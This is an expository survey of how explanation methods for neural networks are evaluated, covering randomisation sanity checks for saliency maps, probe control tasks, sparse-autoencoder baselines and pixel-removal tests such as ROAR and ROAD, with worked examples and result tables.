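An explanation should change little when the input hardly changes, but it should change a great deal when the model is replaced with one that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on the second requirement. The researchers destroyed what a network had learned, ran the explanation method again on the same image and compared the two maps. If the maps match, the first cannot have depended on what the network learned. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the correct map would be.

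### Resetting weights and shuffling labels

The first test replaces a network's weights with random numbers. In one version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers in turn from output to input, computing a new map after each step, until they had replaced all the trained weights. In the other, they randomised a single layer and kept the rest as trained. They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps, and two small networks, one with convolutional layers and one without. They trained each small network on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

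In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7, and trained a new network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of the training examples. A network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They then compared the new network's maps with those of a normally trained one. They ran the test only on the two MNIST sets, but illustrate it with a medical example. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

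They compared maps in four ways:

- **Signed rank correlation** orders the pixels in each map from the most negative attribution to the most positive and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
- **Absolute rank correlation** does the same after dropping the minus signs.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of the maps, patch by patch.
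- **Correlation of gradient histograms** compares the directions of the edges in the maps.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation. Their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to a network that estimated children's ages from X-rays and to a copy with completely random weights, and the two maps were practically indistinguishable. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed, but they still marked most of the digit and would have looked plausible to anyone who did not know about the shuffling.

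The verdict on Grad-CAM is not clear-cut, because on Inception v3 its structural similarity stayed near the top of the range, as did that of the two methods that failed.

### Why Integrated Gradients looks unchanged

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues reset several blocks of Inception v3, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the maps, and three of the four measures stayed well above zero. But the fourth, signed rank correlation, fell to about zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers.

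Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. A tiny image with four black pixels, coded as 0, and four white ones, coded as 1, shows the effect. Suppose the gradients at the white pixels are 1 or −1, in a different order for each network:

| Network | Attributions of black pixels | Attributions of white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
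| Random | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

The two maps have a correlation of 0, but their absolute values are identical. The network determines only the signs, because the shape comes from the image. A heatmap that shows absolute values therefore hides the part of the explanation that depends on what the network learned.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this by leaving out the multiplication. Resetting a few layers then made the maps from Inception look random, and the structural similarity was about half as high as with the multiplication. The paper also tested BERT, a language model, on judging whether film reviews were positive. The Integrated Gradients attributions for BERT changed as soon as layers were reset, with or without the multiplication. A language model represents each word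 as a long list of numbers. The word's score is the sum of the attributions for those numbers, and the positive and negative attributions largely cancel.

They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to random weights for text than for images. Part of that difference comes from the measures, since they used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for signs, for text. When they used signed rank correlation for both, the typical value was close to zero in each case.

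### Maps that resemble an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no trained model, so its output cannot explain one. Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Edges often coincide with the object the network named, so a viewer who expects the map to mark that object may take the edges as confirmation.

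They traced the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. Their example is a one-layer network that applies the same small filter at every position, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, these ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of active ReLUs changes there.

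A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Take a filter with the arbitrary weights −3, 1 and 3, which apply to a pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself and its right neighbour. Where the row drops from 2 to 1, the filter's output is negative at the two pixels beside the drop, and their ReLUs switch off. In the middle of a long row, the gradients are:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
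| **Pixel value** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gradient** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient marks the edge even though the filter is untrained, and it correctly explains this very simple network. In a deep network with random weights, the ordinary gradient passes through many such layers and soon looks like noise, whereas Guided Backpropagation keeps the outlines. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Weili Nie and colleagues, who found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. This helps explain why its maps are insensitive to the later layers.

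### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images in these experiments made failure likely. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do so too. In that case the two maps match even if the method is faithful. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

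They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. In the examples they show, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from the map for a random network. They got a similar result with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label.

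A single clear case of this kind refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. The original failures still stand, because on an ordinary photograph the method may still produce the same map for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also judged only a small number of maps by eye and gave no similarity scores. They conclude more broadly that if both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation can pass, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

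The results also depend on the model. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to three networks that locate objects in photographs. For 15 detections, they scored by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and their smoothed versions all scored 7 points on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 point and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

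Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that passing depends more on the model than on the method. For Guided Backpropagation, this is because the method differs from the gradient only in how it treats ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so on this network the method just computes the gradient. The score of 7 is therefore no evidence that Guided Backpropagation works on networks with ReLUs.

### Noise and the order of randomisation

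Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that Guided Backpropagation does badly in the randomisation test but well in a test that blurs the regions each map ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. In the blurring test, it clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, as did several variants of LRP, which divides the score among neurons layer by layer. Several of the researchers had helped to design LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked independently.

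They begin with the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, structural similarity contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get almost the best possible score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a gradient map may change after randomisation partly because it was noisy to begin with.

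Their second argument concerns the order of randomisation. Resetting only the top layers leaves the lower layers processing the image as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after the reset. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a neuron with random weights, and one group's signals are at least ten times as strong as the other's. Binder and colleagues prove that the chance of the weak group outweighing a positive contribution from the strong one is at most about 3 per cent.

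Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, resetting the weights of one late layer left the logits for the 1,000 classes strongly correlated with their old values. Since the model had hardly changed, a faithful explanation should hardly change either.

These arguments undermine rankings based on how quickly a map changes. They only partly excuse Guided Backpropagation, because the cascade ends with every layer reset, leaving no learned lower layers to preserve the map. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model changes. They recommend using the test to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare two methods that both pass. They also report that Sundararajan and Taly, two designers of Integrated Gradients, pointed out in a 2018 reply that their method passes if one keeps the signs.

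Anna Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test by introducing two new versions in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) describes both in detail. The "smooth" version resets the layers from the bottom up and averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Each gradient-based method's maps from before and after randomisation then looked more alike, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument about noise. But the largest gap in structural similarity between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The noise that this averaging can remove therefore accounts for a small part of the differences between methods.

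The "efficient" version compares only the original network with a fully random one and does not measure similarity at all. It measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network and $\xi$ is the entropy of the attribution values, which is high when they are spread evenly over their range. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and data, and no method was best on all four.

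This version avoids the problem with structural similarity, but it ignores where values occur in the map, because the entropy depends only on how often each value occurs. If randomisation moved all the highlights from the dog to the cat without changing their values, $q$ would be zero even though the map now highlighted a different animal.

### What a pass and a failure prove

A method that fails the test gives nearly the same map for a trained network as for one that has learned nothing. Its map therefore cannot show what training added for that network and that kind of image, which makes it unsuitable for debugging them. Drawing this conclusion also requires checking that the comparison kept the signs of the map's values and that the reset changed the model. The failure does not prove that the method ignores the weights in every case, as Yona and Greenfeld's results on digits show.

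Passing a randomisation test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly. A heatmap of random numbers generated from the weights would change whenever the weights were reset, so it would pass, but it would be useless as an explanation. Likewise, Grad-CAM's pass is not evidence that it highlights the right region. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues call their tests sanity checks and use them to reject methods rather than to certify them.

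### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study the inside of language models face a similar problem. They often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal activity. High accuracy might mean that the network has learned parts of speech, or that the probe has learned them from its training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separate these possibilities by giving the probe a second, meaningless task. They assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and the word keeps that label wherever it occurs. No linguistic knowledge can help with this, so the probe has to memorise the label of every word. They define

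$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with a training set of about 40,000 sentences. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons reached 97.3. On the control task, however, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the larger one 92.8, which gives selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. The larger probe could memorise almost any labelling, so we can infer little about ELMo from its success on the real task. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

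They also applied the probes to an untrained network that received the same word representations as ELMo's layers. This control corresponds to the random weights in Adebayo and colleagues' test.

| Network activity from | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Larger probe: accuracy | Larger probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
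| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer seems hardly better than an untrained network for predicting parts of speech, and with the larger probe it is slightly worse. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained network succeed by recognising individual words, since most words usually keep the same part of speech from one sentence to the next. Individual words are harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe that does equally well there probably relies more on information ELMo has computed from context.

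That reading shows a weakness of selectivity, which depends on how easily a probe can recognise words as well as on how much it can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related criticism. It tested a method that puts the question to a language model as a prompt, which scored 74.48 per cent on a control task. This was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although other evidence in the paper suggested that it was the best. The paper disputes the assumption that a network's activity cannot contain random labels, because the identity of the word determines each label and the activity contains information about that identity.

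Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is available in the network, not that the network uses it. Researchers still use control tasks, which they adapt to the shortcut they want to rule out. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their counterparts with shuffled labels.

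### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept, and label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

There are too many features to label by hand, so a language model usually labels them. It writes a description of each feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which words in other texts activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the predictions would be less accurate if the underlying model had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on language models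 from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

Trained and random models had similar scores in many settings, especially with the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with fresh random noise. A likely reason for the similar scores is that text already consists of many distinct items that each occur rarely. A random network can preserve this structure, and an autoencoder then finds features such as "this particular word", which are easy to describe.

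Heap and colleagues measured a difference between the features of trained and random models, whereas the tests of saliency maps showed the same explanation appearing for two different models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few words. The autoencoders may have described both kinds of model correctly. The problem was the score, which is high when a feature is easy to describe, whether or not the model had to learn it. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title identifies the metrics as the problem.

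Other studies have found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite 2023 work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which the same kind of score separated trained from random models with a single layer. This fits Heap and colleagues' own finding that the gap is wider for small models. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues answer that chess differs from language, because a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data.

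Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder but not the language model. Each autoencoder feature has a direction in the space of the model's activity. In their mildest baseline, they set these directions at random and let training move them only slightly, keeping the cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. These autoencoders scored about the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's factual statements (0.73 against 0.72).

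The features could still learn a good deal under this limit, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with an unrelated target. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and reconstruction quality fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design. Training therefore does improve the features, but a poorly trained autoencoder would still do fairly well on common measures.

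Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while accounting for 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent, and nearly all of the features when they were equally common. The researchers criticise the evaluation methods and say that their criticism is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

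The random starting weights of an autoencoder also affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the starting weights, and found that only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. They advise researchers to treat such a set of features as one useful way of dividing up the model's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

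## Removal tests

A map can pass a randomisation test and still highlight the wrong features. Removal tests check the highlighted features directly. If a network relies on the pixels that a map ranks highest, removing them should lower the network's score more than removing other pixels.

### The deletion test

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a measurement. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their heatmap values. They then replaced the squares with random pixels one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the score $f$ for the class the network had originally predicted. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the total number of replacements, their measure is

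$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean an average over images, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Suppose replacing two squares in an image lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5 and then to 0.3. The AOPC for that image is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.33. If replacing the same squares in the opposite order lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8 and then to 0.3, the AOPC is only about 0.23. A heatmap therefore gets the highest AOPC when it ranks first the squares whose replacement lowers the score most.

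Samek and colleagues compared gradient maps, Deconvnet and LRP on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, replacing 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of each image. LRP did best on all three and Deconvnet came second. Several of the researchers had designed LRP, though they point out that the test does not use the rule LRP is built on. On one dataset, gradient maps did worse than a random order. The network was trained on a different collection of photographs, and they suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

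The same problem affects the deletion test, because a photograph with 100 squares of coloured noise is also unlike anything the network saw in training. If the score falls, the network may have lost information it was using, or the noise may have disrupted its processing. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it in that form.

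### Removing and retraining

They therefore made retraining part of the test, which they called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute a map for every training and test image, and rank the pixels of each image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

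The better the ranking, the more accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on ImageNet and on photographs of food (Food-101) and birds (Birdsnap). They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each condition. As controls, they used a random ranking and the Sobel edge filter, neither of which depends on the model. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly after removal of the top 90 per cent of pixels.

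| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Squared SmoothGrad of gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad of gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

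The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random, except that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 per cent of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy at 65.02 per cent, almost as high as on the original photographs.

The two successful methods also average over noisy copies of the image, but they discard the signs. If $M_j$ is the map for the $j$th of $n$ noisy copies and $\bar{M}$ is the average of these maps, then

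$$\text{squared SmoothGrad} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_j^2, \qquad \text{VarGrad} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (M_j - \bar{M})^2$$

Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, and another has a gradient of 1 in both. SmoothGrad gives the first pixel 0 and the second 1. Squared SmoothGrad gives them 9 and 1, and VarGrad gives them 9 and 0. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad differ only by $\bar{M}^2$, so they nearly agree when positive and negative gradients cancel. Hooker and colleagues found that this cancellation was common.

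Squaring a single map without averaging made the basic methods slightly better than random. The two methods that combined squaring and averaging did far better. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for future research, but they noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

### What retraining changes

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data, for which they knew which features were informative. Each example has 16 features, and its label depends on whether a hidden number $z$ is positive:

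$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Here $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random and vary between examples, while $a$ and $d$ are fixed lists of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$. The researchers then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking, but when they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were removed.

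They take this as evidence that retraining is necessary, but the original model may have used those 12 features. A two-feature version shows how. Let $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly. The second feature contains no information about $z$ by itself, but the model needs it to cancel the noise in the first. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes the output to $z + \eta$ and makes the predictions worse, so the deletion test correctly shows that the model depends on $x_2$.

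A linear model fitted to the 16 features will generally use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel shared noise. A retrained model can manage without them because the other four are enough to cancel most of that noise. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which can differ from what the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but if accuracy stays high, that does not show the map was wrong, because the new network may have learned to use other pixels that contain the same information.

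### Why good maps can do worse than random

Redundant information can explain why a good map does no better than random, but not why Integrated Gradients did clearly worse. Hooker and colleagues found a possible clue when they trained networks on only a tenth of the pixels in ImageNet images. Accuracy was 70.38 per cent with the tenth that Integrated Gradients ranked highest, 68.20 per cent with the tenth it ranked lowest, and about 63.6 per cent with a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were therefore more informative than a random sample.

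In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) trace much of this to negative attributions. Suppose a network uses stripes as evidence for both "tabby cat" and "tiger", but more strongly for "tiger". In a photograph of a tabby, the stripes may get a negative attribution because they raise the tiger score more. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so it removes the stripes from photographs of tigers and leaves them in photographs of tabbies. Stripes then occur only on tabbies, and the retrained network can use them to distinguish tabbies from tigers perfectly.

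The softmax can make a feature's attribution negative even when the feature raises the logit of the class being explained. If the "tabby" and "tiger" logits both start at 0, and these are the only two classes, the probability of "tabby" is 0.5. If stripes add 1 to the tabby logit and 3 to the tiger logit, that probability falls to about 0.12, so the negative attribution correctly describes the stripes' effect on it.

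Cai and colleagues considered two remedies: ranking pixels by the absolute value of their attributions, and keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, so that a better map should leave accuracy higher. They also replaced full retraining with brief fine-tuning of the original network's last layer, using 10 per cent of the data and a tenth of the training time. This takes about a hundredth of the computation, and because the other layers stay frozen, the tested network remains much closer to the one the map explains.

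On three small image datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random in the original ROAR test. In versions of the test that keep the highest-ranked pixels, Integrated Gradients did best on all three datasets. On ImageNet, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients did best for a ResNet-50, but plain Integrated Gradients was close to random for SwinT, a transformer.

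Cai and colleagues treat the success of Integrated Gradients on the small datasets as support for their test, because theory had led them to expect it. This is partly circular, since the purpose of the test is to find out whether methods with good theoretical properties work in practice. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage, because the test used the method's baseline input to represent missing pixels. The method's failure on SwinT is more informative, since it shows the test can give a result its designers did not expect.

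### Clues in the shape of the gaps

Removing pixels leaves gaps whose shape or position can reveal the class. For example, a network might have to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR removes pixels on that side. A retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the gap, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

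Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that this happens with ordinary photographs. They trained a network only on the masks, black-and-white pictures showing which pixels a method would remove. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the complete images.

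They describe the effect in terms of mutual information, written $I(A; B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right, which the test is meant to measure, is the information the remaining pixels provide once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the part of the mask's information that cannot be recovered from the altered image. If every missing pixel has the same colour, the gaps are easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and barely offsets the information in the mask.

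Rong and colleagues therefore made the gaps harder to see. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little random noise. The four nearest neighbours have weights of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together.

To see whether this helped, they ranked eight methods in two ways, removing either the most important or the least important pixels first. With a fixed colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, which means essentially no agreement. With the new filling, it was 0.61. The new filling also made retraining matter much less. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. They therefore stopped retraining, which cut the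 time for testing one method from over an hour to about 33 seconds and let them test the original network again.

The new filling also reversed a prominent result. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad now came first, and squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad came last. Agreement between versions of a test is a good sign, but it does not prove the ranking is right, because versions that use the same filling can share the same error.

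### Blurry maps and random rectangles

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that the arrangement of the removed pixels also affects the scores. They compared two random rankings, one that removes scattered pixels and one that removes a single rectangle. Neither contains any information about the model, but their scores on photographs of birds were very different. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks in per cent.

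| Share of image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

A network can still recognise a bird when the missing pixels are scattered evenly, because neighbouring pixels contain similar information, but a missing rectangle can hide the whole head. A method can therefore get a good ROAR score just by highlighting connected areas.

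Song and colleagues tested this on real maps by blurring them before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the finished map, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

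A map can deserve a better score after blurring. If the map is correct on average but noisy from pixel to pixel, blurring can make its ranking more accurate without adding information. The rectangles are stronger evidence of mistaken scoring because they contain no information about the model.

This bias may account for part of the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, the two methods that seemed to remove whole objects. Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet results fit this suspicion. Networks trained on only the tenth of pixels that squared SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 63.25 per cent accuracy, no better than networks trained on a random tenth. On the other two datasets, the highest-ranked tenth beat a random tenth, so the method does find useful pixels. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how smooth the maps are alongside ROAR scores, but do not recommend abandoning ROAR.

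In a second critique, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) question the use of pixels altogether, pointing out that ROAR's result depends on how the data are encoded. Two images might differ in a hundred pixels but in only one number after a change of coordinates, so ROAR would have to remove a hundred features under the first encoding and one under the second. ROAR also removes each pixel completely or not at all, so it can give the same score to two maps that weight the important pixels differently. Park and colleagues instead shift the whole image in the direction opposite to its attributions, then use an image-generating model to make the result look natural again. Cai and colleagues object that this gives researchers less control over what has changed in the image, since the generating model also changes it.

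### Removing words repeatedly

Text can contain redundant evidence. A film review might read "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a faithful method marks only "great" and the researcher removes it, a retrained model can still recognise the review as positive from "liked".

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10 per cent of words, retrains the model, computes the importance of the remaining words with the new model, and repeats. In the second round, a faithful method should mark "liked". On the artificial data with 16 features, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR gave the same result as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR gave a worse one.

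They applied it to eight text datasets and two types of model, an LSTM (an older design that reads words in order) and RoBERTa, a transformer. Their score is the area between the accuracy curves for random and for guided removal, as a percentage of the largest possible area. Negative values are worse than random. Three of the datasets show how much the results varied:

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
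|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Answering artificial questions (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

No method was consistently best, and Integrated Gradients often didn't improve on the gradient enough to justify about 50 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method in general and that users should test the methods on their own task and model.

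In Recursive ROAR, removals can still reveal the class. If the procedure masks "bad" in every negative review, any review that still contains "bad" must be positive. Madsen and colleagues say this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. They also acknowledge that their test evaluates a type of model rather than one particular trained network. Repetition makes this problem worse, because each round explains a model trained on more heavily altered text than the last.

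### Infidelity and maximum sensitivity

Deletion and ROAR use only the order of the features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also uses the sizes of the attributions. Let $\phi$ be the list of attributions and $I$ a change subtracted from the input. Their measure is

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I \left[ \left( I \cdot \phi - \big( f(x) - f(x - I) \big) \right)^2 \right]$$

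The product $I \cdot \phi$ is the predicted fall in the score, based on the attributions, and the other term is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so lower is better.

The result of a removal test depends on which features the researcher removes. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where removing a feature means setting it to zero, the gradient gives attributions of (1, 1) and Shapley values give (½, ½). Removing either feature alone lowers the output by 1, which the gradient predicts exactly, while the Shapley values predict a drop of ½. Removing both features also lowers the output by 1, but in this case the Shapley values are exact and the gradient predicts a drop of 2.

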